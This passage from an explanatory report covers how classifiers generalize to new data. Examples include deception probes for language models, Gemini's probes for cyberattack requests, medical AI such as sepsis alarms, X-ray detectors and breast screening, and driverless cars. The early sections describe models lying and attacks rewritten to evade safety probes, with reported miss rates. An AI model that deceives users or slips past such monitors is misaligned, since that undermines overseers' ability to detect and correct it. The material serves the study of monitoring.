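|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
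| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is worse than chance, meaning the probe usually gives the honest answer a higher deception score. Across all four model sizes, transfer scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.87. The 0.87 came from the second-smallest model, using a probe trained on role-play and tested on factual lies. The same probe scored 0.85 on contradicted beliefs.

In 29% to 41% of the factual-question examples labeled deceptive, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite being instructed to deceive. The probe detected these examples just as well as the successful lies, so it seems to have learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than false answers. The probe could still help a company that wants to know whether somebody has told its model to lie, but these results are weak evidence that it would detect a model that lies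 without being told to.

One of the other explanations Kumar tested was that the probes detect uncertainty, since a model might be less sure of its next word when it lies. The correlation between probe scores and a measure of uncertainty never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the signal related to uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. These results seem to rule out that explanation for these datasets.

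Kumar also argues that deception can't correspond to a single direction in the activations, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variation scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weaker, because that direction need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, and it scored almost perfectly. The failures to transfer are better evidence that no single direction works for every kind of deception.

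The most encouraging result is that adding a few writing styles to the training data improved the probe's performance on styles it had never seen. When the largest model wrote in eight unfamiliar styles, such as poetic or sarcastic, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. After Kumar added four of those styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983. Some of this recovery came from using a different layer, because a probe trained at the new layer without any extra styles already averaged about 0.92. The cross-dataset failures are a harder problem, and the style experiment doesn't show that more varied training would fix them.

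### The probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has the best-documented case of probes moving from experiments to a public product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini, its main language model.

The training data included ordinary traffic, attack requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short, but the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. This table compares error rates on short and long prompts.

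| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| A probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

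The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 2 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 120 tokens, the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1, the average for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this didn't prevent the problem.

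Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One probe of this kind flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

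The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can still stand out in a long prompt, but a single stray token is less likely to trigger a false alarm. The attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but including those prompts made training 22 times more expensive.

The selected probe transferred successfully to long prompts, although it had never trained on them. This success depended on knowing which change to expect. Kramár and colleagues built a test for long prompts, saw that the existing probes failed it, and designed new ones that passed. They conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable design and diverse training data.

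The selected probe was weaker on some other tests. It missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, and 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks and 14% of the multi-turn ones. Kramár and colleagues say all their methods are far from robust against determined attackers.

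The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks each prompt, and its overall error is similar. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe to classify the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their tests, this combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

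Google's probes need a very different threshold from Redwood's story filter. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate would make most flags false alarms, and here a false alarm affects a real customer. The researchers therefore chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The selected probe flagged only 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, whereas the story filter flagged 25.5% of harmless sentences. However, the probe missed about one in 12 short attacks.

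### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

A probe can still rank prompts well in a new setting even though its old threshold no longer works. If every score shifts by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the number of prompts above a fixed threshold can change.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centered on 0 and those of harmful prompts follow one centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. These scores are totals before the probe converts them into numbers between 0 and 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if every score in the new setting is 1.5 higher or lower.

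| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 higher | 0.998 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 lower | 0.998 | under 0.01% | 43% |

Length, language or formatting could cause such a change. EuroSCORE had a similar problem, in that it still ranked heart patients accurately by risk after its predicted risks had become much too high.

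In Fomin's results, false-positive rates varied widely between datasets at a fixed threshold. At 0.5, the Llama probes flagged 0.4%, 2.0% and 7.6% of the prompts in three harmless datasets left out of training, and 17.4% in a fourth, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A company that had tested its probe only on the first dataset would have expected one false alarm in 250 prompts, but could get more than one in six when screening emails.

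Differences like these can also lower the AUROC that Fomin reports, because he pooled all the left-out datasets to calculate it. If a probe gives every prompt in one dataset a higher score, harmless prompts from that dataset can outrank malicious ones from another, even if the ranking within each dataset is perfect. Part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from such shifts in scores between datasets. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold, so some of their probes might also rank unfamiliar prompts better than the near-zero accuracies suggest.

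A new threshold wouldn't fix the deception probe with an AUROC of 0.15, because it usually scored honest cases above deceptive ones. A new threshold might help the probes in the Gemini experiments. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts, while the probe using the highest-scoring tokens did roughly the reverse. Shifted scores could explain both patterns, but error rates at one threshold can't show whether the ranking had also deteriorated.

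If only the scores have shifted, the developer can easily correct for this by moving the threshold. Nearly all prompts to a chatbot are harmless, so the developer can sample them and set the threshold at the score that 1% of the sample exceeds. In the second row of the table, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 3.83 and restores both original error rates. A sample of 10,000 prompts is enough to set the false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

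But this works only if harmful prompts have shifted by the same amount. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts rise by 1.5 and those of harmful prompts stay the same. The AUROC falls only to 0.96, but with the new threshold the probe misses 43% of harmful prompts. Monitoring incoming prompts could reveal the shift in harmless scores, but the developer would need harmful examples from the new setting to discover the missed attacks. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 such examples, with no misses, to show that the probe misses fewer than 1% of harmful prompts.

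## Field studies in medicine and driving

Medicine and driving offer some of the best chances to compare a classifier's test score with what happens when people use it. Hospitals usually find out who was ill, because patients get worse, have more tests or come back with symptoms, and police record serious car crashes. A chatbot company may never find out which harmful prompts its classifier missed.

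### X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

In a retrospective validation, the least expensive kind of evidence, researchers run a finished classifier on stored cases from another hospital, where the diagnoses are already known. This can show whether accuracy carries over to that hospital's patients, but not what doctors would do with the answers or whether patients would benefit.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. The table shows each network's AUROC for pneumonia on new patients.

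| Trained on | Same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks much better than the others only when the two groups of patients are mixed, where it scored 0.931. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single site.

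Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. If you draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined data, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right, plus about half of the rest by chance. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, which used no information from the lungs, and its AUROC was 0.861. A network could easily learn to rank patients this way, since one they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

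They then tested this explanation by choosing patients so that only the pneumonia rates differed. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the score on the original test set rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 in the table could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885.

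Newer networks also perform worse on X-rays from collections they weren't trained on. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested each trained network on the other three. Across the 84 external tests, the median fall in AUROC was about 0.28, and only three tests showed no fall. The size of the fall depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network. Networks trained on a Spanish collection lost 0.11 to 0.14 on NIH's images, but 0.30 to 0.39 on Stanford's.

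These losses are much larger than those in the earlier study, and bad labels may explain some of the difference. Two radiologists who checked samples from two of the collections each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. But the networks could also have relied on shortcuts, because a separate classifier could tell the four collections apart almost perfectly.

Thresholds also transferred badly. One network trained on NIH's images flagged nearly every image from a Boston hospital, catching 99.9% of the findings but correctly clearing only 0.1% of the images without them. The safety probes in the previous section had mostly made the opposite error, misclassifying unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

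### Learning from the letters on an X-ray

The first COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut, because their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, as with the safety probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative ones from NIH. The detector did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

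To find out what the detector was using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters marking the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the detector's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the X-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

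The detector also seems to have learned something about the disease, because it sometimes relied on the lung areas of the X-rays. The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models dropped just as much, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

They also found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass external validation, like the collapsed-lung detector that relied on chest tubes.

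It isn't clear that these detectors ever harmed anyone. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis*, at least one reached several hospitals, but DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors relied on laboratory tests. Better data collection seems to have helped since then. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts in a dataset. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

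### How large the losses usually are

Famous failures may not be typical, so systematic reviews are a useful check. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology in 2022. 70 of the algorithms did worse on external data than on their developers' data, and 21 of them lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 16 did not get worse.

A 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 91 studies of programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The median AUROC was 0.886 in tests that used data from six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 in external tests that covered the patient's whole stay. These medians come from different sets of studies, so the gap of about 0.10 doesn't measure how much a typical program's AUROC drops from one kind of test to the other. Whole-stay tests are also harder, because every uneventful hour is another chance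 for a false alarm.

The same review reported a utility score, which rewards timely alarms and penalizes late, missed and false ones. Perfect timing scores 1, and a program that never raises an alarm scores 0. The median score fell from 0.381 in internal tests to −0.164 in external ones. By this measure, the typical program in an external test was worse than no program, even though it ranked patients much better than chance.

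### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

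Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing about 1,700, and raised no alarm in 83% of stays without sepsis. It raised alarms in nearly 7,000 stays, and only 12% of those alarms were correct.

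Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. The researchers instead used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. One of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two scores measured agreement with different labels.

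The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. Results varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scores it produced in live use during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version kept running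 in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were fairly close to these results. The next table uses a threshold at each site that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
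|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The figure in the bottom row is below 60% because the model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total.

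The model did better at hospitals where more patients arrived already developing sepsis, which seems easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long stay. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

A validation like this doesn't measure whether the predictions prevent deaths. To estimate that, researchers often compare patient outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a system. Boussina and colleagues did this for COMPOSER, a different sepsis model, in two emergency departments in San Diego. After the departments began using it, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of about 17%. The researchers adjusted for trends and for differences between patients, but a before-and-after study can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time, such as in staffing, treatment or the mix of infections.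 The period before COMPOSER also included some of the worst of the pandemic.

### Eye photographs in clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but photographs of the retina can reveal the damage early enough to treat it. Google developed a classifier for these photographs. On stored photographs from Thailand's national screening program, it identified 97% of the patients who needed a referral and cleared 96% of the others.

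Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Under the study's rules, patients with ungradable images had to see a specialist, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because this meant a long journey for some of them.

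The classifier was still as accurate as before on the pictures it accepted. Its developers had designed it to reject pictures rather than risk a wrong grade, which is sensible when a mistake could blind someone, but in a clinic every rejected picture creates work for somebody. The stored pictures had given little indication of how much work this would be.

Studies based on observation and interviews can explain why a system causes trouble, but they can't give a reliable error rate. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured error rates in a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. Their study came from the same research program as the well-known failure, but it was one of the better successes. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients. Retina specialists who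 reviewed the pictures caught 84.8% and cleared 95.5%.

An American system called IDx-DR went further and made the referral decision without a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it prospectively in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. Before the trial began, the researchers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed on how well the system had to perform.

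| | Earlier test on stored images | Required in the trial | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease caught | 96.8% | above 85% | 87.2% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 87.0% | above 82.5% | 90.7% |

The share of disease cases the system caught was about ten percentage points lower than in the earlier test. Some of that drop may come from a stricter standard of comparison, since the trial's expert graders used wider photographs and scans that the system never received. The system gave a result for 96.1% of patients. The FDA authorized the system in 2018, the first time the agency had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result.

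An AI system that misses 13% of cases may still be worth using unsupervised, because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate AI exam or the usual referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. If those rates held, an AI exam that catches 87% of cases would find much more disease than a specialist who catches every case but sees only 22% of patients.

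### A randomized trial of breast screening

A randomized trial compares two groups that differ only by chance and by the treatment. This is the best way to find out whether using a classifier changes patients' outcomes, though it does not separately measure the classifier's accuracy.

The largest such trial in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a risk score from the AI system determined whether a second one did. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

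| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. They are the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which the researchers had defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal because the upper end of that interval was just under the 20% limit.

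ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish this, since a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The improvement in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant, but its benefit to patients is less clear. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So radiologists using AI found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have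 found, or that might never have caused harm. On the other hand, there were fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), and the improvement in detection applied to invasive cancers in particular. Longer follow-up would show how much the earlier detection helps patients.

The saving in labor is clearer. AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

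None of this required near-perfect accuracy. The AI-supported screening classified about 98.4% of women correctly. A program that labeled every woman healthy would have been right for about 99.2%, because fewer than one in 100 had cancer.

### What the successful systems have in common

In Sweden's MASAI trial and the retinal trials, researchers tested the finished systems on new patients, in the clinics where staff would use them, and decided beforehand what would count as success. Each system also had a specific job. The MASAI system determined how many radiologists should read a mammogram, and IDx-DR determined whether a patient needed to see an eye specialist. Staff knew what to do with each result, whereas they didn't always know how to respond to a sepsis alarm that was usually wrong.

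Broad training data probably helped, particularly for the breast-screening system, whose developer had used mammograms from several countries and several makes of machine. But breadth wasn't enough for Epic's first sepsis model, which the company had built on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The makers of IDx-DR also kept the data in use similar to the data in development by allowing only one model of camera, training the people who used it, and having the software prompt them to retake poor pictures. The camera restriction excluded clinics with other equipment.

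These cases can't show which of the features mattered most. Systems that reach a large trial have already passed earlier tests, and developers are less likely to publish results for systems that failed them.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The data cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

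| Type of crash | Difference from the human rate |
|---|---|
| Any suspected serious or fatal injury | 85% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower |

The Waymo data come from incident records, and trips were not randomly assigned to Waymo or human drivers, so the comparison depends on finding comparable human driving. Kusano and colleagues used human crashes on similar roads in the same areas and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove most. They also had to estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but American companies must report these crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the count.

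The differences for injuries are too large for these problems to explain easily. The record is still too short to judge deaths. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average driver would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are no worse than average. The results also don't apply to other companies' cars, or to roads and weather that Waymo's cars had rarely encountered.

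### How a car can be safer than its classifiers

These crash rates don't imply that Waymo's image classifiers make fewer mistakes than human vision does, because a crash usually requires several things to go wrong in a row. This is similar to the pilots who make frequent errors and correct them.

One reason is that a car classifies the same object many times. Suppose a classifier misses a pedestrian in 20% of video frames, and the car reacts if it detects the pedestrian in at least five of the ten frames captured in one second. If the errors are independent, the car fails to react in that second only about 0.6% of the time.

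As with stacked classifiers, extra camera frames help less when their errors aren't independent. If the camera misses a pedestrian in dark clothes every time, more frames won't help. But Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light and so works in the dark.

A car can also respond correctly to an object it has misclassified. Labeling a pedestrian "bicycle" is an error on a test set, but a car should brake for both. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Better classification might have saved her, but so might software that kept tracking an object whose category was uncertain.

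A self-driving car can slow down when its classification of an object is uncertain, much as a clinic can send a doubtful mammogram to a second radiologist. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 60 to 40 kilometers an hour cuts it by more than half, and the sensors have more time to observe the object. But a car that brakes for every shadow will annoy its passengers and may be hit from behind.

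Caution works only if the cautious action is safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision on the car's side, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the car needed to stay where it was.

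## Predicting and watching performance in use

The Michigan evaluation of Epic's sepsis model appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. A hospital would rather know a classifier's accuracy on its own patients before adopting it, and notice quickly if the accuracy later falls. Inputs are easy to get, but correct labels are slow and expensive to obtain. According to *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), the performance of chest X-ray models at other institutions varies widely, and nobody can know it in advance without labels from those institutions. Researchers have nevertheless developed several methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data.

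### Counting the doubtful answers

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence. If it gives its chosen labels an average probability of 94%, about 94% of them should be right. But modern networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which can work even if the probabilities are wrong:

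1. Run the classifier on labelled examples from the original source and record its error rate.
2. Find the confidence level that leaves exactly that share of the examples below it.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled examples from the new place. The share that falls below the same level is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test scans, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 100 scans. The method only matches the totals, so these don't have to be the same 100 scans. If confidence is below 0.7 on 6% of the scans at a new hospital, the predicted accuracy there is 94%. The method assumes that low-confidence answers and wrong answers become more common at the same rate.

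Garg and colleagues tested this on many kinds of changed data. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy after a standard correction for overconfidence on the original data.

| Data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, then other collections of digits | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, then newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
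| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the categories stay the same but their members change, as when a dog detector is trained on some breeds and then used on others. The method is still more accurate than average confidence on these data, but a prediction that is off by 11 or 18 points isn't much use to a hospital.

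### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, because unlabelled data don't show how the labels relate to the inputs. A method can estimate accuracy for any classifier only if a further assumption fixes that relation.

A small example shows the problem. At one hospital, half of the patients are sick. All the sick patients have a shadow on their scan, and so do 20% of the healthy ones. A program that calls every shadow "sick" is wrong about 10% of patients. At a second hospital, 36% of the unlabelled scans show a shadow. There are at least two explanations:

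- **Covariate shift.** Shadows are rarer, but a shadow means the same thing as before. At the first hospital, one patient in six with a shadow was healthy. If that still holds, the program is wrong about 6% of patients.
- **Label shift.** Sickness is rarer, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. If 20% of patients are sick, they account for 20 points of the 36%, and healthy patients with shadows account for the other 16. The program is wrong about 16% of patients.

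The scans are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which error rate is right. To find out, somebody has to either label some scans or know something about the second hospital, such as how many of its patients are sick.

Average thresholded confidence can handle one important kind of change, a shortcut becoming less reliable, at least in theory. Garg and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier that uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. In their model, the classifier has low confidence only when the two features point to different labels, which is also when it makes mistakes. If the shortcut becomes less reliable, low-confidence answers and mistakes increase together, so the estimate stays correct. But if strong examples of the reliable feature disappear from the data, the method overestimates accuracy.

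### Overall accuracy is the easy part

These methods estimate overall accuracy, but the user of a high-stakes classifier often cares more about how many dangerous cases it misses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tried to estimate that too. They used skin-lesion images and two photo collections in which they had made some classes much rarer than others. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so applying the same correction to every class can worsen the estimates for individual classes.

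Their remedy is to set a separate correction for each class the network predicts. For average thresholded confidence, this means one confidence threshold for images the network classifies as harmless and another for those it classifies as dangerous. Across 197 changes to the data, this reduced the method's average error in estimating overall accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 points.

The estimates for individual classes were much worse. The average error across four methods fell from 20.4 to 15.0 points for sensitivity (the share of a class that the classifier catches) and from 31.2 to 27.0 points for precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Combining several confidence scores reduced the errors further, but errors of this size would hide the difference between a screening program that catches 95% of cancers and one that catches 80%. Rare classes are usually the dangerous ones, and they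 are the hardest to estimate because a developer has few labelled examples to calibrate on.

### Using agreement in place of accuracy

Miller and colleagues' line relates accuracy on original data to accuracy on changed data, but drawing it requires labels for the changed data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to draw a similar line without those labels, by measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. In their tests, agreement between pairs of networks followed a line only when accuracy across many networks did, and the two lines were then nearly the same.

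A developer can use this pattern as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on labelled examples from the original source.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the original data and on unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line. If the points don't lie close to it, don't trust the prediction.
4. Use the line to convert each network's original accuracy into a prediction for the new data.

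A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three networks. The networks can be snapshots saved from a single training run, though this makes the predictions slightly worse. The table gives the refined version's average error in percentage points.

| New data | Agreement on the line | Average thresholded confidence | Does agreement follow a line? |
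|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1.1 | 1.2 | yes |
| A second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 3.9 | 4.4 | yes |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 2.1 | 1.1 | yes |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | yes |
| Lymph-node tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | no |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 | no |

The main advantage is the check in step 3, which average thresholded confidence lacks. On the lymph-node tissue, a developer could see that the agreement rates were scattered and would know, without any labels, that test accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy at the new hospital.

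The check can fail. On the second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, accuracy and agreement both follow very straight lines, but the slopes differ (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement). For a network with 99% accuracy on the original test, the agreement line predicts 95.8% accuracy on the new one, while the accuracy line predicts 93.3%. A developer without labels would expect about four errors in 100 instead of nearly seven. The estimate could be further off if the meaning of the labels changes. If a hospital defines sepsis differently, the networks will give the same answers and agree as often as before, but more of their answers will count as wrong.

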